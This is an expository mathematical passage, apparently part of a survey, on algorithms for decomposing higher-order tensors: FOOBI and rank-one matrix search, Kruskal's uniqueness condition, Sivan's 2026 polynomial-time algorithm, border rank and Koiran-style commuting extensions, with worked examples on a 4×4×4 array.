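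Statements about the rank of almost all tensors also differ between the real and complex numbers. Consider the 2×2×2 tensor whose slices are the identity and a rotation by 90 degrees. The product that Jennrich's algorithm computes from these slices has eigenvalues i and −i, so the tensor has rank two over the complex numbers but no real decomposition into two terms. The eigenvalues stay non-real when the entries change slightly, so the real 2×2×2 tensors with real rank above two form a set of positive volume. The uniqueness theorems avoid this difficulty because they start from the components. If we build a tensor from r generic real components, and r is in the range where generic decompositions are unique, the tensor has rank r over both the real and complex numbers.

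## Tensors of order four and higher: unfolding and the search for rank-one matrices

Jennrich's algorithm handles at most n components because it needs linearly independent factors. Tensors with more indices can avoid this limit because multiplying the factors of a component in pairs gives vectors of length n², which can be linearly independent even when the factors themselves are not.

### Grouping indices

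Let T be a tensor of order five with components a_s⊗b_s⊗c_s⊗d_s⊗g_s. If we treat the first two indices as a single index with n² values, and do the same with the next two, T becomes an n²×n²×n tensor of order three. Each component is still a rank-one term, with factors a_s⊗b_s, c_s⊗d_s and g_s. Jennrich's algorithm works if the products a_s⊗b_s are linearly independent, the products c_s⊗d_s are too, and no two of the g_s are parallel. Generic factors meet these conditions up to r = n². The algorithm returns each a_s⊗b_s as a vector of length n², which we can reshape into the n×n matrix a_sb_sᵀ to read off a_s and b_s up to scale. For symmetric tensors, Janzamin and colleagues give the limit n(n + 1)/2, because the products a_s⊗a_s all lie in the space of symmetric matrices.

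The 4×4×4 array with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere has a counterpart of order five, with 2 where all five indices are equal and 1 elsewhere. Its components are built from the same five vectors, e_1, …, e_4 and the all-ones vector 1. These vectors are dependent, since e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4 = 1, but the five matrices e_i⊗e_i and 1⊗1 are independent, because the e_i⊗e_i are diagonal and 1⊗1 has nonzero entries off the diagonal. Grouping four of the indices into two pairs gives an array of size 16×16×4. With slice weights x = (1, 2, 3, 4) and y = (1, 1, 1, 1), the nonzero eigenvalues in Jennrich's algorithm are 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the vectors e_i, and 10/4 = 2.5 for the vector 1. All five differ, so the algorithm finds all five components, whereas it finds none in the array of order three.

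For order k, Jennrich's algorithm needs two groups of indices with independent products and at least one further index. It therefore handles up to n^m generic components, where m is (k − 1)/2 rounded down. The limit is n² for orders five and six, n³ for order seven, and only n for order four, since one of the two groups then has to be a single index.

A method specific to order four is still useful because the number of entries grows quickly with the order. With n = 512, a tensor of order four has about 69 billion entries and one of order five has about 35 trillion. If the entries are statistics estimated from data, a higher order can also require more samples.

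### Finding the rank-one matrices in a subspace

De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso published such a method in 2007, called FOOBI ("fourth-order-only blind identification"), for identifying more signal sources than there are sensors. Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Computing linear sections of varieties*, restate FOOBI as a search for rank-one matrices in a linear subspace. The steps below are for a tensor with components a_s⊗b_s⊗c_s⊗d_s.

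1. Unfold the tensor into an n²×n² matrix M, with the first two indices as the row and the last two as the column. Then M is the sum of the matrices (a_s⊗b_s)(c_s⊗d_s)ᵀ. For generic factors and r ≤ n², M has rank r, and the products a_s⊗b_s span its column space.
2. Choose any basis of the column space and write its vectors as n×n matrices U_1, …, U_r. These are mixtures of the matrices a_sb_sᵀ and usually have high rank. Every matrix in the space has the form X = x_1U_1 + … + x_rU_r.
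3. Require that X have rank one. This holds for a nonzero matrix exactly when all its 2×2 minors vanish, that is, when X_ij X_kl − X_il X_kj = 0 for every pair of rows i, k and every pair of columns j, l. There are n²(n − 1)²/4 such equations, and they are quadratic in the coefficients x_p.
4. Replace each product x_p x_q by a new unknown Y_pq. The equations are linear in the symmetric r×r matrix Y, so ordinary elimination solves them. If q_s is the coefficient vector of a_sb_sᵀ, then Y = q_sq_sᵀ is a solution, and so is every combination of these matrices.
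5. Suppose there are no other solutions. Every solution is then QDQᵀ, where Q has the columns q_1, …, q_r and D is diagonal. Take two random solutions Y and Z and compute YZ⁻¹. As in Jennrich's algorithm, the eigenvectors of this product are the columns of Q.
6. Use each q_s as coefficients to form a multiple of a_sb_sᵀ, and read off a_s and b_s. The products c_s⊗d_s then follow from linear equations, because the a_s⊗b_s are independent.

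Step 5 succeeds because the vectors q_s are independent, since they are the coordinate vectors of r independent matrices in an r-dimensional space.

In the order-four counterpart of the example, the column space consists of the matrices with t in every entry and x_1, …, x_4 added along the diagonal. A minor with one diagonal entry and three off-diagonal ones is (t + x_i)t − t² = x_i t. A minor with two diagonal entries is (t + x_i)(t + x_j) − t² = x_i x_j + t(x_i + x_j). If all the minors are zero, then the four products x_i t are zero, and therefore so are the six products x_i x_j. Of the 15 unknowns in Y, only the squares of x_1, …, x_4 and t remain free, so the solutions form exactly the five-dimensional space that step 5 requires. FOOBI therefore finds all five components of this array.

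Success also certifies that the decomposition is unique. The rank of a linear combination of the matrices q_sq_sᵀ equals its number of nonzero coefficients, so the only rank-one matrices among the solutions are multiples of the q_sq_sᵀ. The only rank-one matrices in the column space of M are then multiples of the a_sb_sᵀ. Since M has rank r, every decomposition of the tensor into r terms must use exactly these matrices, and their linear independence determines the remaining factors. Finding rank-one matrices in an arbitrary subspace is NP-hard, but Johnston and colleagues' algorithm either returns a complete list with a certificate or reports failure.

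The first step alone is also enough to find the tensor's rank, since M has rank r for generic components when r ≤ n². No comparable method exists for order three, where every flattening that only rearranges the entries has rank at most n. Janzamin and colleagues point out that refolding a matrix of rank n² gives an explicit order-four tensor of rank at least n². Constructing an explicit n×n×n tensor whose rank grows faster than n is still an open problem, and a solution would imply lower bounds on circuit size that researchers have sought for decades.

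### Where spurious solutions enter

The method can fail when the column space contains rank-one matrices that belong to no component. For example, if a_1 and a_2 are parallel, a_1b_1ᵀ + αa_2b_2ᵀ has rank one for every α. For generic components, this does not happen when r ≤ (n − 1)².

The other failure comes earlier, from the replacement in step 4. The true unknown x gives a rank-one matrix Y = xxᵀ, but the linear equations do not require Y to have rank one, so they may have solutions that are not combinations of the q_sq_sᵀ and correspond to no matrix in the column space.

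Counting equations and unknowns shows when this must happen. If we use the matrices a_sb_sᵀ themselves as the basis, the coordinates of the solutions change but the dimension of the solution space does not. The diagonal unknowns Y_ss are then free, because each a_sb_sᵀ satisfies every equation by itself. The equations must force all r(r − 1)/2 off-diagonal unknowns to zero, but there are only n²(n − 1)²/4 equations, one for each minor. For n = 4, there are 36 equations. Nine components give 36 off-diagonal unknowns, but ten give 45, which leaves at least nine dimensions of spurious solutions. For large n, the off-diagonal unknowns outnumber the equations once there are more than about n²/√2, or 0.71n², components.

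Dastidar, Weicht and Wein (2025), in *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace*, tested the algorithm on both sides of this limit. They built random subspaces, some spanned entirely by rank-one matrices and others containing only a few or none. In 6,992 cases within the limit, the algorithm recovered the rank-one matrices almost to machine precision, or correctly reported that there were none. They also ran 2,481 cases one dimension above the limit, where the right answer was still unique. For these, they modified the last steps to tolerate small inconsistencies, to see whether spurious solutions only make the result less accurate. In every case with something to recover, the worst-recovered matrix was still at least 16 degrees from the true one, and its error averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (a right angle). Even a few spurious dimensions ruin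 the result because two random solutions no longer share a diagonalisation.

Multiplying the minors by further polynomials before linearising gives a hierarchy of stronger tests. A high enough level recovers generic rank-one matrices up to r = (n − 1)², but generally not in polynomial time. Even a fixed level d requires computations in spaces whose dimension grows like n^(2d), so the lowest level, d = 2, is the practical one.

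### The proved thresholds

Counting gives an upper limit, but proving that the method works below it took longer. Kothari and colleagues name a 1991 paper by Cardoso as a precursor. De Lathauwer analysed the search for rank-one matrices in 2006, and the FOOBI paper of 2007 relied on that analysis to claim success for generic tensors with up to n(n + 1)/2 components. Johnston and colleagues later published a counterexample to a crucial lemma from 2006, which left the guarantee without a proof, although the algorithms were sound as far as they could tell.

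Their own theorem covers subspaces of n_1×n_2 matrices and guarantees success for

r ≤ (n_1 − 1)(n_2 − 1)/4.

The only property of the minors that the proof uses is their number. It requires n_1n_2 independent minors for each dimension of the subspace, so dividing the number of minors, n_1(n_1 − 1)n_2(n_2 − 1)/4, by n_1n_2 gives the bound. For an order-four tensor, the bound is (n − 1)²/4 components.

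Dastidar and colleagues doubled the bound by examining the minors themselves. They arranged the equations in a matrix with one row per minor and one column per off-diagonal unknown, and proved that its columns are independent for generic components if r ≤ (n_1 − 1)(n_2 − 2)/2. For n = 512 this guarantees 130,305 components, 1,023 fewer than the 2007 claim. They conjecture that the method works up to the counting limit, which is 185,002 components for n = 512. They proved the conjecture by computer in 3,703 small cases, using random integer examples modulo 997. The cases include 4×4 matrices, so the method works for nine generic components when n = 4.

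Symmetric tensors have fewer independent minors and need separate bounds. Johnston and colleagues guarantee n(n − 1)/6 components at order four, which is 43,605 for n = 512. Dastidar and colleagues conjecture about n²/√6, roughly two and a half times as many. Their computer proofs cover side lengths up to 21.

The subspace search extends to higher orders if rank-one tensors, which quadratic equations can also describe, replace the rank-one matrices. The table compares this search with grouping for n = 512. The last column gives the counting limit on uniqueness, which is n^k/(kn − k + 1) for order k.

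| Order | Grouping and Jennrich's algorithm | Subspace search | Counting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 512 | 87,495 |
| 4 | 512 | 130,305 | 33.6 million |
| 5 | 262,144 | 262,144 | 13.8 billion |
| 6 | 262,144 | 50.2 million | 5.9 trillion |

The subspace search gains most over grouping at even orders, where grouping leaves one index unused. Neither method comes close to the counting limit, and at order four the exponent probably can't improve. Kothari and colleagues cite evidence that efficient algorithms fail beyond about n² components, even when they are random.

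At order three, the search by itself helps only when one dimension is larger than the others. The slices of an n_1×n_2×n_3 tensor span the matrices a_sb_sᵀ if the third factors are independent, which requires n_3 ≥ r. An n×n×n² array therefore allows about n²/2 components, but an n×n×n cube allows only n. Kothari and colleagues do apply the search to cubes, as a subroutine after a Koszul–Young flattening, a larger matrix described in a later section.

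### Perturbed components and noisy entries

All these thresholds apply only to exact tensors. When the entries contain errors, the key quantity is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the products a_s⊗b_s.

Grouping often improves the conditioning, because the inner product of a⊗a and b⊗b is the square of the inner product of a and b. For the five vectors of the recurring example, scaled to unit length, grouping lowers the inner product of 1 with each e_i from 0.5 to 0.25. The smallest singular value rises from zero to 0.71, and the condition number is only 1.7.

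Some factors have products that remain nearly dependent, so Bhaskara and colleagues analysed grouping in their smoothed model, where random noise shifts every factor. Each product a_s⊗b_s has n² entries but depends on only 2n independent random numbers, so standard results on matrices with independent entries don't apply. Janzamin and colleagues report that Bhaskara and colleagues still proved a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are these products. The bound is polynomial in the size of the perturbation and the dimension. Grouping followed by Jennrich's algorithm therefore tolerates small errors in the tensor. For odd orders k, this covers on the order of n^((k−1)/2) components.

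FOOBI has more steps at which errors can enter. It must determine which singular values of M count as zero, then find the solutions of a large linear system with inexact coefficients. The original version is more stable because it diagonalises all the solutions together rather than just two chosen at random, but this does not guarantee that it can withstand substantial noise.

Ma, Shi and Steurer gave one in 2016, with a different algorithm for symmetric tensors of order four. It uses the sum-of-squares method, which replaces a polynomial optimisation problem by a large convex one. Suppose the input is the sum of the terms a_s⊗a_s⊗a_s⊗a_s plus an error tensor E, and let A be the matrix with columns a_s⊗a_s. If the largest singular value of E, unfolded to n²×n², is at most δ times the square of A's smallest singular value, the algorithm returns every a_s up to sign, with a relative error of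 at most a constant times δ times the condition number of A. In the example, the unfolded error can have size up to δ/2, and the relative error is then at most a constant times 1.7δ.

Janzamin and colleagues consider sum-of-squares algorithms too slow to use in practice. In 2019, Hopkins, Schramm and Shi introduced a robust algorithm based on spectral computations. According to Dastidar and colleagues, neither algorithm can handle more components than FOOBI.

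The subspace search of Johnston and colleagues still has no such analysis when the subspace contains rank-one matrices to recover. In 2024, Bhaskara, Evert, Srinivas and Vijayaraghavan analysed the smoothed version of the opposite task, certifying that a subspace contains no rank-one matrices. In Dastidar and colleagues' experiments with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, rounding errors did little harm for random inputs, but errors from finite samples are many orders of magnitude larger.

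### Filling in the missing order

Grouping works well at order five and poorly at order four, which suggests extending an order-four tensor to order five by computing the missing entries. The moment matrix extension algorithm of Brachat, Comon, Mourrain and Tsigaridas does this for symmetric tensors. If each factor is scaled so that its first coordinate is 1, with a weight λ_s absorbing the scale, the entries of the order-four tensor are moments of r weighted points, that is, weighted sums of products of up to four of the remaining n − 1 coordinates. An order-five tensor with the same points and weights contains all these moments and those of degree five.

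The algorithm treats the higher moments as unknowns. With the right values, the matrices that Jennrich's algorithm forms from the different slices all have the same eigenvectors, so they commute. Requiring them to commute gives polynomial equations in the unknown moments. Some of these equations are linear, because the unknown moments are multiplied only by known ones. Others contain products of two unknowns, and systems of such equations generally take a lot of computation to solve.

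*Efficient Tensor Decomposition via Moment Matrix Extension* (Shi, Lindberg and Kileel, 2025) shows that the amount of computation needed depends on the regularity of the decomposition, which is the smallest k for which the k-fold products z_s⊗…⊗z_s of the factors are linearly independent. The regularity is 1 for linearly independent factors and 2 for the five vectors of the recurring example. When it is low enough relative to the order of the tensor, the polynomial system can reduce to a linear one.

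For generic symmetric tensors of order four, they prove that linear equations suffice up to r = 2n − 1 components, where n is the side length. With n = 512 this is 1,023 components, about twice Jennrich's limit but far below the 43,605 that the subspace search guarantees. They conjecture that the method can handle on the order of n² components, with a larger leading coefficient than earlier guarantees, and give computer proofs for side lengths from 3 to 18. Like the other algebraic methods, theirs assumes exact arithmetic.

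More unusually, the extension algorithm can work even when the decomposition is not unique. A symmetric tensor corresponds to a polynomial. For example, e_1⊗e_1⊗e_2 + e_1⊗e_2⊗e_1 + e_2⊗e_1⊗e_1, the rank-three limit of rank-two tensors from the first section, corresponds to 3x²y. Shi and colleagues show that the algorithm decomposes every tensor whose polynomial is a single monomial like this one, and that it explicitly describes all the shortest decompositions. Jennrich's algorithm and FOOBI succeed only when the decomposition is unique.

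## Kruskal's condition and its 2026 algorithm

For order-three tensors, the algorithms described so far find at most n components, so they fail on the 4×4×4 array with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, which has five. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal published a condition that guarantees a decomposition is unique, and these five components meet it. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the components whenever Kruskal's condition holds.

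### Kruskal's condition

The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. It never exceeds the ordinary rank and can be far lower, since two parallel columns are enough to bring it down to 1. Let A, B and C be the matrices whose columns are the first, second and third factors of r components, and let k_A, k_B and k_C be their Kruskal ranks. Kruskal's theorem states that if

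k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2r + 2,

then the sum of the components has rank r and only one decomposition into r terms.

In the 4×4×4 example, all three matrices have the columns e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4 and the all-ones vector. Any four of these columns are linearly independent, because the all-ones vector has no zero entries and so is not in the span of any three of the e_i. Five vectors in four dimensions are always dependent, so each matrix has Kruskal rank 4. The ranks sum to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, which is exactly the 2·5 + 2 = 12 that the condition requires, so the five components are unique.

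A matrix with n rows has Kruskal rank at most n, so the condition can hold only if 3n ≥ 2r + 2, which means

r ≤ (3n − 2)/2.

This limit is about one and a half times the side length, and generic factors reach it. For n = 512, it allows 767 components. The limit is lower for arrays with few slices. Koiran points out that for n×n×4 arrays, the theorem proves uniqueness only up to n + 1 components.

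The inequality can't be relaxed. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, cite a proof by Harm Derksen that uniqueness can fail when the sum of Kruskal ranks is 2r + 1. For example, the sum of four generic components in the 3×3×3 format has infinitely many decompositions, and its Kruskal ranks satisfy 3 + 3 + 3 = 2·4 + 1. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes that the condition is not necessary for uniqueness. At n = 512, generic decompositions stay unique up to at least 87,494 components, more than a hundred times Kruskal's limit. However, Kruskal's theorem provides a test for a particular tensor without assuming that its components are generic.

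### A weaker condition that is easier to check

Lovitz and Petrov replaced the Kruskal ranks by ordinary ranks, at the price of one inequality for each subset of the components. Let A[S] be the matrix that keeps only the columns of A belonging to the components in S. Their condition for order three is

rank A[S] + rank B[S] + rank C[S] ≥ 2|S| + 2 for every set S of at least two components.

This also implies that the decomposition is unique. Taking S to be the whole set again gives 3n ≥ 2r + 2, so r can still be at most (3n − 2)/2 for n × n × n tensors. However, more tensors within this limit qualify.

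Every decomposition that satisfies Kruskal's condition also satisfies this one. For a set S of s components, rank A[S] is at least the smaller of k_A and s, and the same holds for the other two matrices. If all three Kruskal ranks exceed s, the three ranks for S add up to 3s, which is at least 2s + 2 because s is at least 2. Otherwise, at most two Kruskal ranks exceed s. Reducing each of those to s lowers the sum of the Kruskal ranks by at most r − s, so the three ranks for S add up to at least 2r + 2 − 2(r − s) = 2s + 2.

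The converse is false, as this sum of four terms shows:

e_1⊗e_1⊗e_1 + e_2⊗e_2⊗e_2 + (e_1 + e_2)⊗e_3⊗e_3 + e_3⊗(e_1 + e_2)⊗e_4.

Three of the first factors lie in a plane, and so do three of the second factors, so the Kruskal ranks are 2, 2 and 4. They add up to 8, but Kruskal's condition requires at least 10. Jennrich's algorithm doesn't apply either, because only the third factors are linearly independent. Lovitz and Petrov's condition requires a sum of at least 6 for each pair of components, 8 for each triple and 10 for all four. Every pair gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The two triples whose first or second factors lie in a plane give 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, and the other triples give 9. All four components give 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, so the condition holds and the decomposition is unique.

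With two components, each of the three ranks is at most 2, so they reach the required total of 6 only if each is exactly 2. Therefore, no two components may share a factor, even up to scale, in any of the three positions. This requirement is necessary because two components with a shared factor make any order-three decomposition non-unique through the rotation problem. It is a real restriction when the components are features of a neural network. At higher orders, two components need only differ in three positions.

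Lovitz and Petrov derive uniqueness from a theorem about splitting. A set of rank-one tensors splits if we can divide it into two groups whose spans have only zero in common. For order three, this happens whenever the whole set spans at most (d_1 − 1) + (d_2 − 1) + (d_3 − 1) dimensions, where d_1, d_2 and d_3 are the dimensions that the first, second and third factors span. Suppose the 4×4×4 array were also a sum of five or fewer other terms. The five known components and the negatives of the new terms add up to zero, so together they span at most 9 = 3 + 3 + 3 dimensions, and the set splits. Since the two spans share only zero, each group must also add up to zero. At least one group contains no more new terms than known components, and the inequality for that subset lets us split it again. The process ends with one known component equal to one new term. We can remove this pair and repeat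 the argument with the rest, so the two decompositions are the same.

The two conditions differ sharply in the cost of checking them. Lovitz and Petrov wrote in 2021 that the cost was essentially the same, since a direct check of either one computes ranks for all subsets of the components. Sivan points out that checking Kruskal's condition is NP-hard, because it includes the NP-hard problem of computing a Kruskal rank, whereas the newer condition has a polynomial-time check. Define

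f(S) = rank A[S] + rank B[S] + rank C[S] − 2|S|.

The condition holds if f(S) is at least 2 for every set of two or more components. Adding a component to a set never raises f by more than adding it to a subset of that set, because a vector that is independent of the larger set is also independent of the smaller one. Functions with this property are called submodular, and known algorithms find their minimum in polynomial time. The empty set has value 0 and single components have value 1, so minimising over all sets would not show whether the larger sets reach 2. Sivan therefore minimises f separately for each pair of components, over all sets that contain both. With 767 components, this takes 293,761 minimisations, whereas there are more than 10^230 subsets.

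### Earlier algorithms

Kruskal's proof does not show how to find the components. Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues asked in *Open Problem* (2014) whether algorithms can reach the uniqueness threshold. Sivan recalls that they offered $100 for settling whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists under Kruskal's condition.

Algorithms earlier than Sivan's look for unusual combinations of slices. The combination with weights x is the sum of the matrices ⟨x, c_s⟩a_sb_sᵀ, so components drop out when x is perpendicular to their third factors. In the 4×4×4 array, the lowest rank of any nonzero combination is 2, which occurs when x is perpendicular to three of the five third factors. Up to scale there are ten such combinations, one for each choice of three factors: the four slices themselves and the six differences between two slices. For each third factor, six of the ten weight vectors are perpendicular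 to it and therefore lie in one hyperplane. If we know the ten weight vectors, we can find the five hyperplanes that each contain six of them, and the directions perpendicular to these hyperplanes are the third factors. Jennrich's algorithm then finds the factors a_s and b_s from combinations that remove all but a few components.

Domanov and De Lathauwer's *Canonical polyadic decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) reduced the problem to eigenvalues, but one phase of the method has a combinatorial running time. *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*, by Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan (ICALP 2026), gave the version with hyperplanes and bounded its running time by n^O(k), where k is 2r + 2 minus the largest sum of two Kruskal ranks. This is polynomial if k stays fixed, for example when the Kruskal ranks are r, r − 1 and 3. At the largest number of components that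 Kruskal's condition allows, however, k equals n. With n = 512 and 767 components, the number of special combinations exceeds 10^200.

Bhargava and colleagues call their proof of Kruskal's theorem the first algorithmic one, but Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, credit Domanov and De Lathauwer with the first. They also prove that, for tensors satisfying Kruskal's condition, computing even the dimension of the set of weights that produce low-rank combinations is NP-hard in the worst case. This approach was therefore unlikely to yield an efficient algorithm.

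### Sivan's algorithm

Sivan's algorithm uses random combinations, but it combines slices from all three directions in one antisymmetric matrix. For order three, the steps are as follows.

1. Place the three factor spaces side by side in one space of 3n dimensions, which is 12 for the example. The factors of component s become the vectors (a_s, 0, 0), (0, b_s, 0) and (0, 0, c_s). Together they span a three-dimensional space F_s.
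2. Antisymmetrise. Replace each rank-one term by the sum over all six orderings of its three vectors, with a minus sign for each odd ordering. This operation is linear, so we can apply it to the entries of T without knowing the components.
3. Draw a random vector p = (x, y, z), where x, y and z have length n, and contract the antisymmetric array with it, which means multiplying along one index by p and summing. The result is a 3n×3n matrix Ω_p. In blocks of size n×n, its rows are (0, M_z, −M_y), (−M_zᵀ, 0, M_x) and (M_yᵀ, −M_xᵀ, 0). Here M_z is the combination of the ordinary slices with weights z, while M_y and M_x combine the slices along the second and first index in the same way.
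4. Compute the kernel of Ω_p, draw a random vector q from it, and form Ω_q by the same rule.
5. Restrict both matrices to the column space of Ω_p, which has dimension 2r. This gives two 2r×2r matrices, 10×10 in the example. Multiply the second by the inverse of the first and compute the eigenvalues of the product. There are r distinct ones, each with a two-dimensional eigenspace.
6. Project onto each eigenspace to isolate the part of Ω_p that comes from a single component. Its upper middle block is a multiple of a_sb_sᵀ, and its upper right block is a multiple of a_sc_sᵀ. Read off the three factors from these rank-one blocks.
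7. Find the scale of each component by solving linear equations, as in the last step of Jennrich's algorithm.

This works because each component contributes proportional matrices to Ω_p and Ω_q. The contribution of component s to Ω_p is an antisymmetric matrix within the three-dimensional space F_s. Antisymmetric matrices have even rank, so its rank is 2, and its column space is the plane L_s of vectors in F_s perpendicular to p. If the r planes are independent, Ω_p has rank 2r, and its kernel consists of the vectors perpendicular to all the planes. Since q is in this kernel, the contribution of component s to Ω_q also has its columns in L_s. Any two antisymmetric matrices with columns in the same plane are proportional, so the contribution to Ω_q is ρ_s times the contribution to Ω_p for some number ρ_s, which is the eigenvalue in step 5.

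For the 4×4×4 array, Ω_p is a 12×12 matrix of rank 10 with a two-dimensional kernel. To see the numbers, let small integers replace the random draw:

x = (1, 2, 1, −2), y = (3, 1, 1, −2), z = (2, 2, 2, −3).

The kernel then contains p itself and, for example, the vector q with the parts

x′ = (2, 6, 4, −10), y′ = (6, 3, 4, −10), z′ = (4, 6, 8, −15).

The first entries of q are twice those of p in all three parts, so the component e_1⊗e_1⊗e_1 has eigenvalue 2. The second, third and fourth entries give eigenvalues 3, 4 and 5 for the next three components. The all-ones component has eigenvalue 1 because the entries in the three parts sum to 2, 3 and 3 for both vectors. The 10×10 product has the eigenvalues 1 to 5, each twice. Projecting onto the eigenspace for 1 leaves a 12×12 matrix whose upper middle block has 3 in every entry, so the block's rows and columns are multiples of the all-ones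 vector. The algorithm thus finds all five components.

Sivan uses Lovitz and Petrov's condition with a theorem that László Lovász published in 1977, which gives the dimension of the span of the planes L_s for a random p. When the components are divided into groups, each group contributes the dimension that its spaces F_s span, minus 1. The smallest total over all divisions is the dimension of the planes' span. If every component forms its own group, the total is 2r. A larger group S spans rank A[S] + rank B[S] + rank C[S] dimensions, so under the condition it contributes at least 2|S| + 1, which is more than its members contribute separately. The smallest total is therefore 2r, and the planes are independent. Sivan applies the theorem again to show that the numbers ρ_s are distinct.

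The algorithm needs the kernel of Ω_p to have at least two dimensions, because the kernel always contains p and Ω_p alone can't separate the components. This requires 3n − 2r ≥ 2, which is equivalent to the earlier limit r ≤ (3n − 2)/2. With 767 components at n = 512, Ω_p has 1,536 rows and rank 1,534, so its kernel has exactly two dimensions. For four generic components in the 3×3×3 format, Ω_p is a 9×9 matrix of rank 8. Its kernel contains only multiples of p, so the algorithm correctly stops at step 4, since there are infinitely many decompositions.

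### What the algorithm settles

Sivan's theorem shows that the answer to the 2014 question is yes. For every tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition, or only Lovitz and Petrov's weaker one, the algorithm finds the components with probability one, in a number of steps polynomial in the number of entries.

Together with the check by submodular minimisation, the algorithm also certifies its answer, so nobody needs to know beforehand that the input meets the condition. If the returned components add up to T and meet the condition, they are the only decomposition of their length and no shorter one exists. Part of this proof is simple. Each rank-one term contributes at most 2 to the rank of Ω_p, so the rank of 10 in the example means that any decomposition has at least five terms. The plain flattening of the array gave a lower bound of only four.

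At higher orders the algorithm contracts with more than one random vector, but the number of components it can recover still grows only linearly with n. At order four the ranks must add up to at least 2r + 3, which allows at most 1,022 components when n = 512. The subspace search from the previous section is guaranteed to recover 130,305 generic components. Grouping the indices of an order-five tensor into the format n²×n²×n lets the algorithm recover n² + n/2 − 1 generic components, slightly more than the n² that Jennrich's algorithm can recover. For n = 512, these limits are 262,399 and 262,144.

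The theorem assumes exact real arithmetic and exact computation of polynomial roots. Sivan doesn't analyze noise, and step 4 of the method is likely to be sensitive to it. If the entries of T contain errors and r is below the ceiling, the rank of Ω_p generally rises above 2r. The kernel from which we would draw q then shrinks to one or two dimensions, and a one-dimensional kernel contains only multiples of p. An implementation would have to decide which small singular values to treat as zero. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (2014) proves that approximate recovery is possible under a robust form of Kruskal's condition if the error is small enough, but it doesn't show that Sivan's algorithm achieves this. Near the ceiling, the known error bounds are polynomial for only a tiny fraction of random factors.

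The paper is a preprint, in a version dated 4 November 2026, and there seems to be no published peer review or independent check of the full proof so far. Sivan has released a reference implementation. In the paper, Sivan reports using ChatGPT to brainstorm and to check and refine arguments, and reports verifying all results independently. The argument is short and relies mainly on linear algebra and Lovász's theorem, so it should be easier for others to check than Kruskal's original proof.

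### Border rank

Even if a tensor's decomposition is unique, fewer components might still approximate the tensor arbitrarily well. The border rank of a tensor is the smallest s for which the tensor is a limit of tensors of rank at most s. The rank-three tensor e_1⊗e_1⊗e_2 + e_1⊗e_2⊗e_1 + e_2⊗e_1⊗e_1 from the first section has border rank 2. A program that fits two components to this tensor can keep reducing the error without ever reaching zero, while the two components grow without bound and nearly cancel.

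Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz prove that this cannot happen under Kruskal's condition, where border rank equals rank. Their theorem needs only k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2r + 1, one less than Kruskal's condition requires, so it also covers a 3×3×3 tensor with four generic components. Such a tensor has border rank 4 even though its decomposition isn't unique.

Their argument uses the low-rank slice combinations from the earlier algorithms. Suppose the 4×4×4 array T were a limit of tensors with four components, which we can take to be generic. Each such tensor has a weight vector of length 1 perpendicular to three of its four third factors, and the corresponding combination of its slices has rank at most 1. As the tensors approach T, some subsequence of these weight vectors converges to a vector that also has length 1. The rank of a matrix can drop in a limit but not rise, so this vector would give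 a combination of the slices of T with rank at most 1. But every nonzero combination of those slices has rank at least 2, so T has border rank 5.

Sivan's matrix gives the same result more directly. With p fixed, any tensor of rank 4, or any limit of such tensors, produces a matrix Ω_p of rank at most 8, but the array produces one of rank 10. Optimisation therefore cannot reduce the error of a four-component fit to zero.

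## Commuting extensions: decomposing from four slices

Two methods older than Sivan's 2026 algorithm also find more than n components in an n×n×n tensor, and both build on Jennrich's algorithm. One cancels the surplus components. The other, by Koiran, enlarges the slices until the components no longer outnumber the dimensions. Koiran's method needs only four slices, and with that few it finds far more components than Sivan's algorithm does.

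### Cancelling the surplus

*Overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition, blind deconvolution and Gaussian mixture models* (Chen and Rademacher, 2020) covers symmetric tensors with n + k components, any n of which have linearly independent factors. If two weight vectors x and y are both perpendicular to the same k factors, the slice combinations M_x and M_y contain only the other n components. These are independent, so Jennrich's algorithm can find them. Subtracting them from the tensor leaves k components, few enough for a second run of the algorithm to find.

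In the 4×4×4 array with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, the component 1⊗1⊗1 drops out of M_x when the weights x_1, …, x_4 sum to zero. M_x is then the diagonal matrix of these weights, and the eigenvectors of M_x M_y⁻¹ are e_1, …, e_4. Subtracting the four components e_i⊗e_i⊗e_i leaves the array of ones.

The factors aren't known in advance, so the algorithm has to guess x and y. It draws random directions, runs both rounds and starts again unless the components it found add up to nearly T. The chance that a random direction is almost perpendicular to k given vectors shrinks exponentially with k. The expected running time is polynomial in n^k and 1/ε^k, where ε is the error allowed in the components. For n = 512, one per cent more components than dimensions means k = 5, which makes n^k about 3.5 × 10^13.

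The case k = 1 is useful in statistics. Suppose data in n dimensions come from n Gaussian clusters with the same unknown covariance matrix. After we subtract the overall mean, the third moments form a symmetric tensor that has one component per cluster and does not depend on the covariance. But subtracting the mean also makes the weighted cluster centres sum to zero, so they are linearly dependent and Jennrich's algorithm does not apply. Chen and Rademacher recover the clusters by cancelling one component, and they prove that their method tolerates small errors in the tensor.

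### Strassen's commutator bound

Koiran's method for larger surpluses grew out of a lower bound on rank that Volker Strassen published in 1983. Take an n×n×p tensor whose first slice T_1 is invertible, and normalise the others by computing N_k = T_1⁻¹T_k. If the tensor has n components, the factor matrices A and B are square and invertible. The slice formula T_k = A D_k Bᵀ then gives

N_k = (Bᵀ)⁻¹ D_1⁻¹D_k Bᵀ.

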